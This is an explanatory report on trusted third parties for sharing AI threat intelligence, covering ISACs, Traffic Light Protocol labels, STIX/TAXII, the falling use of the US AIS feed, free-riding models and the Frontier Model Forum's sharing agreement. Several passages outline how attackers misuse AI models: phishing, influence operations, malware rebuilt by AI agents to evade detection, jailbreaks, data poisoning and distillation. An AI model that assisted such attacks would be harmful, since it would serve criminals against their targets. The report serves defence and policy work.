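# Trusted third parties for sharing AI threat intelligence: how they are designed, governed and funded

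## What a threat-sharing intermediary is and why AI developers might need one

A threat-sharing intermediary is a trusted third party that receives reports of attacks and misuse from several organisations and passes on what it judges fit to share. Its members are called contributors when they submit reports and recipients when they receive what the intermediary passes on, and most do both. Industries such as banking and electricity have shared warnings about hackers this way since the late 1990s. Six large AI developers signed an agreement to do something similar in March 2025.

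Suppose Company A runs a chatbot, and its security staff notice thirty accounts using it to write phishing emails (messages that trick people into handing over passwords) that claim to come from a hospital's payroll office. Company A bans the accounts, but by the next morning the same people have signed up with Company B and are carrying on with its model. To Company B, they look like thirty new customers who want help writing polite emails about payroll. Company A knows the operators' email addresses, working hours and favourite phrasing, but can no longer watch them. The hospital receives the emails but doesn't know that a chatbot wrote them.

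OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a covert influence operation that its competitor Anthropic had exposed earlier that year. The report links it to an actor whose operation "A2Z" OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI made the connection from Anthropic's public report, which the operators could also read.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which a refusal seems to have changed little. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports also mentioned AI models that the operators had deployed locally. Sharing threat intelligence among developers helps much less when attackers run a model themselves,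 because no developer has accounts to ban.

### What counts as AI threat intelligence

AI threat intelligence is evidence about who attacks or misuses AI systems, how they do it, and how to recognise it. It covers both attacks on a model and the use of a model to attack somebody else.

Much of the vocabulary comes from cybersecurity. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an indicator as a technical sign that an attack is imminent, under way or already past, such as the network address of a suspect server. It reserves "threat intelligence" for information that somebody has combined, analysed or put in context to help others make decisions. For an AI developer, an indicator may also be a pattern of account behaviour or a hashed prompt, which is a prompt converted into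 a short code that another firm can compare with its own records without seeing the text.

The simplest kind of threat intelligence identifies an account or a person. While investigating a phishing group whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, OpenAI found that an email address linked to one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Another developer could search its own sign-ups for that address in seconds.

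Descriptions of an attacker's methods are harder to use than file fingerprints but may stay useful for longer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently engaged in Russian state espionage, whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt it until they did not. A fingerprint of an earlier version is of little use against such a group, but a description of the routine remains useful for as long as the group follows it.

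Developers also produce findings about attackers in general. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk actors now differed from low-risk ones in orchestration, roughly how well they got AI to coordinate the steps of an operation, rather than in technical skill. Sometimes the developer is the victim. Anthropic's September 2026 report also covers distillation attacks, in which someone covertly collects a model's outputs on a large scale to train a rival model.

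### Why firms gain from pooling, and why they hold back

Each AI developer sees only part of a threat actor's activity. The phishing group that OpenAI caught had also looked into automating its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI could not confirm whether it did. Even on its own platform, OpenAI says a meaningful share of threat activity falls in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Another organization often has that context. For example, one cluster of Korean-language accounts divided its work into narrow tasks, one for each account, and its indicators overlapped with those in a report by the security company Trellix on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions.

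Customers also hold some of the evidence. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's AI access keys from its software suppliers, then used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner, the supplier and Anthropic each saw a different part of the theft.

Johnson and colleagues argue that pooling threat intelligence allows, in the words of the security specialist Tony Sager, "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". They add that when some organisations block an attacker's routes, others gain some protection even if they ignored the warning.

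More than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among security priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues argue that a failure or attack found by one organisation often stays unknown to others until it recurs. This is informed opinion rather than a count of attacks prevented. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the non-profit through which the six developers share threat information, has offered little further evidence. Its *Progress Update* says that sharing has supported members' safety and security work, but gives no figures or individual cases.

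The value of pooling threat intelligence also depends on how much AI helps attackers, and the evidence on that has changed. In the cyber cases it published in October 2025, OpenAI found no sign that its models had given attackers novel capabilities. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing operations in which, for the most part, AI directly executed or orchestrated the attack. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they are weak evidence of typical misuse. Still, one intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A warning that takes a week to clear a legal department would come too late to stop an attack that fast.

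Company A still has reasons to keep quiet. A report that explains how it caught the thirty accounts reveals part of its detection system, which is a trade secret. If the report leaks, attackers can use it to change their methods, which Johnson and colleagues call "threat shifting". The evidence also consists of people's conversations, which may come from innocent users or identify victims. In one OpenAI case, scammers had ChatGPT produce status reports that identified each target. Competition law is another concern, because rivals who exchange information, and perhaps end up refusing the same customers, can look as if they are coordinating in the market. Company A may also be embarrassed to admit that criminals used its product, and fear that a regulator will treat the admission as grounds for a penalty.

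The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief of May 2026, warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants expect regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Free-riding makes the problem worse, because one company pays to investigate and bears the risk of disclosure while another benefits. Gekker and colleagues suggest membership fees and expected contributions as remedies.

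Anonymous reporting can spare a firm embarrassment, but it does not exempt the firm from privacy and competition law, which bind even firms that are eager to share.

### What a third party adds to direct exchange

AI developers can share threat intelligence directly with each other, and some direct exchange already happens. OpenAI passed indicators to industry partners after several of its 2025 investigations, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners among the sources of its leads. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) focuses on direct collaboration between developers and treats a body like the FMF as a complement.

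Direct exchange gets unwieldy as membership grows. If every pair of firms needs its own agreement, each of *n* firms must deal with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every agreement twice, once from each side, so the total is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

With an intermediary, each firm needs one agreement with the intermediary instead of one with every other firm, so *n* firms need *n* agreements. Six firms need 6 agreements instead of 15, and twenty need 20 instead of 190. An intermediary adds paperwork for two firms, which need two agreements instead of one, and makes no difference to the number for three.

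This arithmetic slightly overstates the benefit of an intermediary, because all the firms could sign one common contract and keep sending reports to each other directly. But they would still have to maintain separate connections, and every report would arrive unmerged and with the sender's name on it. An earlier draft of the NIST guide, *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and Waltermire, 2014), explains that besides forwarding reports, a central hub can combine those from several members, strip out sensitive details, remove the contributor's name and add context.

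Merging reports and concealing their sources work best together. Anonymous contributors may share more, as the 2016 guide notes, but recipients may have less confidence in the reports and cannot tell whether two of them come from independent sources or from the same one. An intermediary that knows the contributors can tell Company B that three members independently saw the same phishing pattern, without naming them. Anonymity is weaker in a small group. In a body of six members, any recipient can rule itself out, which leaves only five candidates.

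The 2014 draft acknowledges the drawbacks of a hub. Every member depends on it, so a failure or backlog there slows them all. A store of threat intelligence attracts attackers. Fees can exclude organisations that cannot afford them, and in the AI case those might well include the hospitals and smaller developers that hold some of the missing information.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The FMF's May 2026 brief distinguishes between them, and that distinction largely determines what an intermediary should and should not do.

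| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing the harm and repairing it |
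| In the invented case | Company A sends the phishing pattern to an intermediary | Company A notifies an authority, if the law counts the campaign as an incident | Company A bans the accounts; the hospital resets stolen passwords |

Sharing is generally voluntary and rests on trust, whereas reporting is usually a legal duty triggered by a defined event. The brief assigns near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels because they fall below the reporting threshold. It also notes that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond.

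Its most contestable advice is that joining a sharing scheme should not inadvertently trigger duties to report. This is reasonable up to a point, because a company that expects every candid message to become a regulatory filing will send fewer of them. But the FMF's members are among the companies that reporting laws would bind, and a regulator could fairly answer that companies must not use a protected channel to avoid legally required incident reports. Both concerns are manageable if the sharing and reporting channels stay separate and sharing something in one never excuses withholding it from the other. According to its slides for a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the FMF takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

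### The bodies that do this work, and where they came from

Three kinds of organization act, or could act, as intermediaries for sharing information about AI threats. Non-profit consortia pass information between the companies that fund them. One is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's June 2026 testimony (Meserole, 2026). Government AI institutes and clearinghouses receive findings from companies and can add information the government holds. Health bodies collect reports from hospitals and clinicians about AI tools that have harmed patients or nearly did.

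Threat-sharing intermediaries predate the AI industry's interest in them. In 1998 a US presidential directive, PDD-63, described information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), voluntary bodies that would gather, clean and distribute threat information for an industry. By 2014 their national council had 17 members. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) launched in July 2023 with a mandate to build sharing channels. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections before all its members signed in March 2025. That July the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security, though *AI Integrity* (2026) objects that the plan directs it at infrastructure sectors that use AI and omits the companies that build frontier models. In July 2026 the White House launched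 a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which collects findings about software flaws from government and industry and coordinates repairs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes its participants as AI developers and providers of essential services. Because Gold Eagle's announced subject is software flaws, it has no obvious place for a list of banned phishing accounts like Company A's.

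## How cybersecurity information-sharing organisations work

An ISAC sends its members warnings in a form their security software can read, and most of its daily work concerns small technical facts. Suppose the phishing group from the hospital example starts targeting banks. Employees at a bank that belongs to an ISAC for financial firms receive an email about their pay, with a link to a fake log-in page. The page's web domain, registered two days earlier, is an indicator.

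### One indicator's route through an ISAC

The bank's analyst submits the domain, the time the first email arrived and a copy of the message. She might fill in a web form, or the bank's software might send the report. CIISI-EU, a sharing group for Europe's financial sector, uses software. According to the *CIISI-EU Community Rulebook*, published by the European Central Bank (ECB), each member has its own small copy of an open-source platform called MISP, which connects to a central copy that a computer-security centre in Luxembourg provides.

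An analyst at the ISAC then checks whether the domain is malicious. If it belonged to a genuine payroll company, every member that blocked it would cut its staff off from their payslips. The analyst looks up the domain's registration date, opens the page on an isolated machine and searches for earlier reports. She also deletes personal details that nobody needs, such as the names of the employees who received the email.

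Some services automate part of the screening of shared information. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs a feed called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). Software checks the feed for personal data and sends possible cases to a human reviewer. CISA also gives each item an opinion score so that recipients can filter out doubtful ones, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security.

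Next, the analyst removes the bank's name and anything else that would identify it, such as the names of its servers or a copy of its logo on the fake page. The ISAC keeps a private record of who sent the report in case another member has a question, so the report is pseudonymised rather than anonymised. *Sharing Is Caring*, which reviews about one million records shared on MISP between 2014 and 2022, argues that there is less reason to keep shared data confidential after simple cleaning. This is persuasive for a web domain, which reveals little about the victim.

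The report also needs a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, which tells recipients how widely they may share it. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the standard, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, which defines four labels and a stricter version of one of them.

| Label | Who may have the information | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it, such as the people in a meeting | The bank tells five analysts on a call how far the intruders got |
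| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Another bank's security team may block the domain but may not warn clients |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | A security company may also protect the banks it works for |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Members may warn their peers at firms outside the ISAC |
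| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The ISAC may publish the domain on its website |

TLP works only if recipients honour its labels. It is not a formal classification scheme, and it does not cover encryption or licensing. A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must get explicit permission from the source, so the ISAC has another reason to record the source's identity. FIRST allows "organization" to mean anything up to the whole membership of a sharing body, so an ISAC has to tell its members whether AMBER+STRICT information must stay within a single member, such as one bank, or can go to all of them.

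The ISAC then writes the report in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format that different companies' software can read. As *DisCTI* (2026) explains, STIX describes a threat as a set of objects, such as indicators, threat actors and attack patterns, connected by relationship objects. The bank's report would contain an indicator object for the domain, an attack-pattern object for phishing, and a relationship object recording that the domain is a sign of phishing. Without that relationship, a recipient would have the domain but little idea where to look for it.

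TAXII (Trusted Automated eXchange of Intelligence Information) is the protocol that carries STIX reports between computers. It supports both central hubs and direct exchange between members, and either side can start the transfer (*Towards Cyber Threat Intelligence for the IoT*, 2024). In a typical hub, a member's software checks the hub for new reports at regular intervals.

A second bank's software picks up the domain this way and adds it to the email filter. It also searches the past week's messages and finds that two employees clicked the link, so the bank resets their passwords. If the second bank reports what it found, the ISAC can tell other members that the campaign is spreading.

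This last stage is often slower. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017) says that ISAC members have to decide whether a warning applies to them and then act on it, which many take days or weeks to do, if they do it at all. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and helped found an alternative to ISACs, so it had a reason to stress the problem. But DHS OIG found a similar obstacle in federal agencies, where many security tools did not support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII and staff could not easily load shared indicators into them.

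### Four designs

Sector ISACs such as FS-ISAC, which has served financial firms since 1999, roughly follow the route above. AIS, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the new C2 ISAC for US communications companies organise sharing differently.

| | FS-ISAC | AIS | Cyber Threat Alliance | C2 ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Financial firms | Government bodies, companies, ISACs and foreign partners | Cybersecurity companies | Eight large communications companies |
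| Who runs it | A non-profit | CISA | A non-profit | A non-profit whose board consists of members' security chiefs |
| Duty to contribute | None; sharing is voluntary | None | A minimum amount | None announced |

A sector ISAC's main advantage is that its analysts know the industry. A bank and a power station use different equipment and face different attackers, so a warning that is urgent for one may be irrelevant to the other. Members also meet in committees and interest groups, where they can ask each other about things that data feeds don't cover.

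AIS lacks that focus but is faster and broader. CISA created it in 2016 under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which protects companies from some liability when they share. It passes on indicators in real time for free. According to CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)*, a company that wants to join has to accept the terms of use, obtain STIX and TAXII software, get a digital certificate, sign a connection agreement and give CISA its network address. A small hospital without a security team could instead receive the feed through an ISAC.

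The Cyber Threat Alliance brings together competing security vendors, and threat intelligence is part of what they sell. Palo Alto Networks says that larger companies in many sharing schemes supply most of the intelligence while smaller ones mostly consume it, which causes resentment. In 2017 the alliance required every member to contribute daily and removed those that did not. The ISAO Standards Organization describes the daily contribution as a minimum sharing requirement.

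The alliance also tries to go beyond lists with "adversary playbooks", which set out an attacker's steps in order so that a defender who misses one can catch the next. Members share ten types of information, from technical indicators to advice on best practice, according to *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (Daniel, 2025), by the alliance's president. Indicators are sent automatically, while analysts discuss the rest. Members' products already run on customers' networks, so a member can use a report to protect customers without waiting for each one to act.

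C2 ISAC has the narrowest membership. AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) lists the founders as AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo. The industry already had a sharing body that dates from 1984 and includes government agencies. IEEE ComSoc's *Analysis & Implications of the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center* describes C2 ISAC as open only to the private sector, and MeriTalk links its creation to declining federal support for sharing between government and industry.

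Eight security chiefs can get to know each other well, and each can order their own company to act. The drawback is that companies outside the group, such as a small regional carrier, benefit only if the eight choose to pass a warning on. C2 ISAC expected to start work in June 2026, so it does not yet have much of a record to judge.

### Falling use of the government feed

AIS has the best-documented record of the four because the 2015 Act required inspectors general to review sharing under it every two years. DHS OIG published these counts. The totals include both indicators and defensive measures.

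| Year | Participants | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The volume of sharing collapsed because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing in 2022, over what The Record reports as unspecified security concerns. Volume recovered because a private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of that year's public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million items. That figure may be too high, because items that appear in two collections are counted twice.

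The inspectors blamed poor outreach, since CISA had no working strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. Companies may also have needed AIS less. CISA wrote in *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* that commercial products now met most organisations' needs, and that users wanted context and precision as well as speed. CISA officials also told the inspectors that recipients minded the volume less than the difficulty of picking out what mattered to their sector. An earlier review covering 2019 and 2020, when volume more than doubled, had found that the information was not always good enough to identify and stop threats, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*.

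AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants. Some participants are ISACs that pass the data on, so it reaches more than 105 organisations. The ten participants who answered the inspectors' questions found AIS useful, but the inspectors had approached 135. Those who replied are probably not typical of AIS users, and even less typical of those who left.

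### How much feeds overlap, and whether they help

Pooling threat intelligence adds more when firms see different attacks. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the feeds of two leading commercial vendors, whose services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. One of the researchers got access by working as an intern for a customer. For 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, the overlap in indicators was only 2.5% to 4.0%, depending on the type of indicator. When an indicator did appear in both feeds, the slower vendor listed it about a month later on average. The team treated indicators as valid for 360 days, a generous period that should have made the overlap look larger.

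A rough calculation shows how little each vendor may see. Suppose each lists 1,000 indicators for one group, and 40 are on both lists. Vendor B has then found 4% of what Vendor A found. If their discoveries were independent, B would probably have found about 4% of everything, and the group would have used around

1,000 × 1,000 / 40 = 25,000 indicators.

The real total could be much smaller, because vendors watch different customers and regions, so their discoveries are not independent. Low overlap could also mean that the lists contain many errors, since two vendors rarely make the same mistake. Nobody has a complete list of malicious activity, so we can't tell which explanation matters more. The study does show that most entries in a second feed are missing from the first, but not whether those entries are correct.

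Newer work on public feeds is consistent with this. *TIBlender* (2026) compares six public feeds with a month of indicators that its system collected from social media. Each feed was missing between 83.0% and 99.6% of these indicators. But the system was first to find only 18.7% of the 1,126 indicators that appeared both on social media and in the feeds.

Much of what organisations share is also repetitive or out of date. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* examined about 6 million STIX objects from ten public sources between 2014 and 2023. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) cites an average of 2,063 unique objects a day in similar data, with 37.89% of objects substantially redundant even within a single provider. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) cites a survey in which 52% of respondents were satisfied with how quickly intelligence arrived and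 46% were dissatisfied with how providers removed expired indicators.

It is harder to measure whether sharing stops attacks. In an experiment reported in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) submitted program files containing traceable network addresses and followed those addresses as security vendors extracted and shared them. Sharing almost always led to somebody disrupting the threat. Vendors that shared only selectively reduced the benefit, and some slowed the response by hours or days. This is the best evidence here that sharing makes a difference, although it concerns security vendors rather than members of an ISAC.

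In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues followed a volunteer group of over 4,000 people who shared information about pandemic-related attacks. *Who Shares What?* (2024) cites that work as evidence that combining commercial feeds improved coverage. Palo Alto Networks gives a more direct example from the Cyber Threat Alliance, in which one shared sample let a member protect 29 organisations. It also says that many members found 40–50% of the shared data new to them. Palo Alto Networks, a founder of the alliance, chose these figures to promote it, but even 40–50% is much lower than the small overlap between Bouwman's two vendors would suggest. Perhaps alliance members were sharing malicious files that circulate widely.

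Customers seem to care less about coverage than researchers do. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds, and they valued well-chosen intelligence mainly because it saved their analysts time. This is a reason to prefer an intermediary that sends a few checked reports over one that forwards millions of indicators. The interviews do not show how many break-ins a member would avoid. A better test would compare break-ins at similar firms with and without access to a sharing scheme.

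### Free-riding and contribution rules

Sharing may not benefit the firm that shares, even when it helps the group. For example, six firms might each have one report they could submit. A firm that submits its report loses 3 units of value, through staff time and the risk of a leak, while each of the other five gains 1. The others gain 5 in total, so each report leaves the group better off by 2.

If *k* of the other firms share, a firm gets *k* if it withholds its own report and *k* − 3 if it shares. Withholding is therefore better by 3, whatever the others do. If all six firms reason this way, nobody shares and each gets 0, whereas each would get 5 − 3 = 2 if they all shared.

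A contribution rule changes the payoff from withholding, because a firm that submits nothing also receives nothing.

| Other firms that share | Payoff if the firm shares | Payoff if it withholds, without a rule | Payoff if it withholds, with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Under the contribution rule, a firm gains from sharing if at least four others share, breaks even if three do, and does better to leave if fewer do. The rule can therefore sustain a group that is already sharing, but it can't start one, because a firm that expects nobody else to share still has no reason to go first. Somebody has to recruit enough members at once or subsidise the early ones.

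A rule that only counts reports is also easy to game. If a worthless report costs 0.5 to produce and satisfies the rule, a firm can submit one and collect 4.5 while the other five share honestly. After the Cyber Threat Alliance's 90-day trial, Palo Alto Networks listed the need to measure members' contributions in more detail as one of the gaps. A strict rule would also exclude a hospital that needs warnings but rarely has anything to report.

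*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) uses an economic model to show that sharing lets a firm reach the same level of security at lower cost. Without suitable incentives, however, firms try to rely on each other's spending and invest too little. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models firms that compete for customers. In that model, sharing and investment in security technology reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more when the firms' products are close substitutes. The last result is encouraging for AI developers, whose chatbots are fairly close substitutes, but both papers are theoretical and neither is about AI developers.

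The example also assumes that a firm gets nothing out of its own report. Daniel disputes this, arguing that sharing forces analysts to defend their conclusions in front of peers and builds contacts that a company will need in a crisis. If those benefits were worth more than 3, firms would share without a rule requiring it, yet the alliance he runs has such a rule.

### What carries over to AI

A sharing body for AI developers could copy much of this. Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels work as well for a report about a banned account as for one about a fake domain, and the STIX data format already has objects for threat actors and campaigns. The history of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) shows the risks of relying on one large contributor and of measuring success by the number of indicators sent.

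Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI model to do something its developer has forbidden, are poorly suited to this kind of sharing. Firms can use a file's hash to find exact copies of a malicious program, but the hash no longer matches once an attacker alters the file. A jailbreak is even easier to alter, because anyone can reword a paragraph. The reworded version has a different hash and may work just as well.

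The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sorts threats to AI systems into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It omits the specific procedures attackers follow because these are too numerous and change too quickly. A useful report on a jailbreak would therefore describe the technique, perhaps with a few examples. Leaking such a report is dangerous because other attackers could learn from it what to try.

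AI threat intelligence is also more likely to contain private information. Web domains rarely contain any, so AIS can use software to check submissions and have people review the exceptions. Users' prompts often contain private information, and if most submissions need human review, real-time sharing is unrealistic.

The small number of developers also makes a sharing group more vulnerable to departures. In the payoff example, if one of six firms leaves, the remaining five still have a reason to share, but if a second leaves, the other four only break even. Two departures would hardly affect a bank ISAC with hundreds of members.

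Repairs may also take longer. A bank can block a phishing domain within minutes, and a developer can ban an account about as quickly. But if a jailbreak exploits something a model learned in training, a lasting fix may require retraining the model and checking that nothing else has broken. Until then, recipients hold a description of a weakness they can't fully repair, so the report probably needs a stricter TLP label than a phishing domain does.

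The Traffic Light Protocol's labels also need some adjustment for AI. TLP:AMBER lets a recipient warn its clients, whom FIRST defines as those who receive cybersecurity services from it. A hospital that only pays an AI developer for access to a chatbot may not count as a client, so the developer might need the source's permission to warn the hospital.

### Existing ISACs or a new body

The AI Action Plan gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the White House's cyber director roles in setting up the AI-ISAC alongside the Department of Homeland Security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The information technology industry's existing ISAC, IT-ISAC, objected. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up separate ISACs for phishing or customised malware. IT-ISAC's members already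 discuss AI threats in dedicated forums. The government can already share any intelligence it has about such threats through existing channels, and sector ISACs know how to adapt it for their members.

A new AI-ISAC would compete with IT-ISAC for members and attention, but IT-ISAC's argument against creating one is sound for attacks that merely use AI. A bank blocks a fake payroll domain the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email, so an AI-ISAC would only send the bank a second copy of the warning.

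The argument is weaker when the AI system is the target, or when the evidence is in a developer's own account records. Most members of a banking ISAC can do nothing about a jailbreak in another company's model and can't ban the accounts behind a phishing campaign. The few developers who can act may be reluctant to describe their weaknesses to hundreds of other companies. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites an AI-run attack that Anthropic detected through its own monitoring as a reason for AI companies and government to share information. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted dedicated systems connecting AI developers, other industries and government. Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, written after Anthropic slowed the release of a model because of its hacking ability.

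It would make sense to send the reports that only developers can use to a small new body, and to send domains, malware and stolen passwords to the ISACs that already handle them. Existing organisations have begun working directly with developers. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security, parent body of the ISAC for US state and local governments, launched a cyber-defence pilot with OpenAI, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026).

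Work on the official AI-ISAC has moved slowly. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), a senior CISA official said in February 2026 that it was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. In November a White House AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). CISA has been missing from public discussion of that task force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without the agency the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

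## Non-profit bodies run for AI developers

The official AI-ISAC is still under discussion. For now, the main sharing arrangement among AI developers is an agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed in March 2025. Other non-profits collect reports from a wider range of organisations but have published little about what they receive. In August 2026 an alliance led by Nvidia proposed another exchange, for cases where AI agents break into systems they should not access.

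### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The agreement is voluntary, so it seems to let a company share without requiring it to. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) calls it a "side agreement", which suggests it is separate from the ordinary membership terms.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) says that, before the agreement, it helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat reports. This required little of the two companies, since they were publishing the findings anyway. The agreement also covers material that a company would never publish.

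A report has to fit one of three categories.

| Category | What it covers | Examples the FMF gives |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks; inputs designed to make a model fail; data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it | Possible threat actors, routes of attack, indicators |
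| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; model autonomy |

The third category goes beyond threat intelligence, because it covers what a model can do before anybody has misused it. For example, a developer might find in testing that its new model can solve a laboratory problem that used to hold up people trying to grow a dangerous virus. If the developer tells the other five, they can check whether their own models can solve it too.

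It is less clear whether Company A could report its thirty phishing accounts. The "threats" category, read literally, covers attacks on a model, whereas these accounts used a model to attack a hospital. If they had used a jailbreak, Company A could report that as a vulnerability, but their email addresses and working hours don't clearly fit any category. Members may read "threats" more broadly, since the agreement lets recipients use reports to build profiles of threat actors. But the FMF says it wants to address the most serious risks from frontier AI, and a payroll scam probably isn't one. Many of the scams and influence operations in OpenAI's and Anthropic's public reports may therefore fall outside the scheme.

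The Frontier Model Forum says it kept the scope narrow so that the teams who build defences against a particular risk get information they can use. That is a good reason for a small group to leave out routine fraud, but someone else then has to handle it.

### What recipients may do with a report

The agreement permits nine uses, which fall roughly into three groups. The last column shows what each group would allow Company B to do after Company A reports a jailbreak.

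| Purpose | Permitted uses | What Company B could do |
|---|---|---|
| Catching attackers | Threat detection and security; monitoring and detection systems; incident response | Search its records for the same technique and plan what to do if it turns up |
| Testing and strengthening its own models and systems | Safe development of models; model evaluations; safeguards; vulnerability assessments | Try the jailbreak on its own model, generate similar prompts and train the model to refuse them |
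| Improving knowledge and internal rules | Safety research; safety guidance development | Study why the jailbreak works and revise its policies |

Each permitted use must serve a safety or security purpose, so Company B's sales staff could not tell a hospital that Company A's chatbot is easy to jailbreak. Its engineers also could not look for weaknesses in Company A's product as part of vulnerability assessment, because that use covers only the recipient's own systems.

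The use of reports about capabilities is harder to restrict. Suppose Company A reports that its model became much better at finding software flaws after a particular change in training. Company B is allowed to build a test for the same ability, but not to copy the change to sell a better coding assistant. An engineer at Company B who has read the report could still use what she learned, and the Frontier Model Forum has not explained publicly how anyone would notice.

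The nine uses also don't mention warning people outside the membership. If a report gave Company B reason to think that criminals were targeting a hospital, none of the listed uses would clearly allow it to tell the hospital. Company A could presumably warn the hospital itself, because the limits apply to recipients.

### Public and private parts of the arrangement

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has described the scheme in general terms. Sharing takes place through a private channel under written protocols, and the legal arrangements are meant to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. But the agreement does not appear on the FMF's *Publications* page, which lists documents up to 31 July 2026.

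The FMF's public descriptions also don't explain what its staff do with a report. They might check it, combine it with others and remove the contributor's name, as an ISAC analyst would. Or they might only run a secure place where members leave files for each other, which would give members few of the benefits of a central hub. Outsiders don't know how long the FMF keeps reports, how many people at each company can read them, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules on using them.

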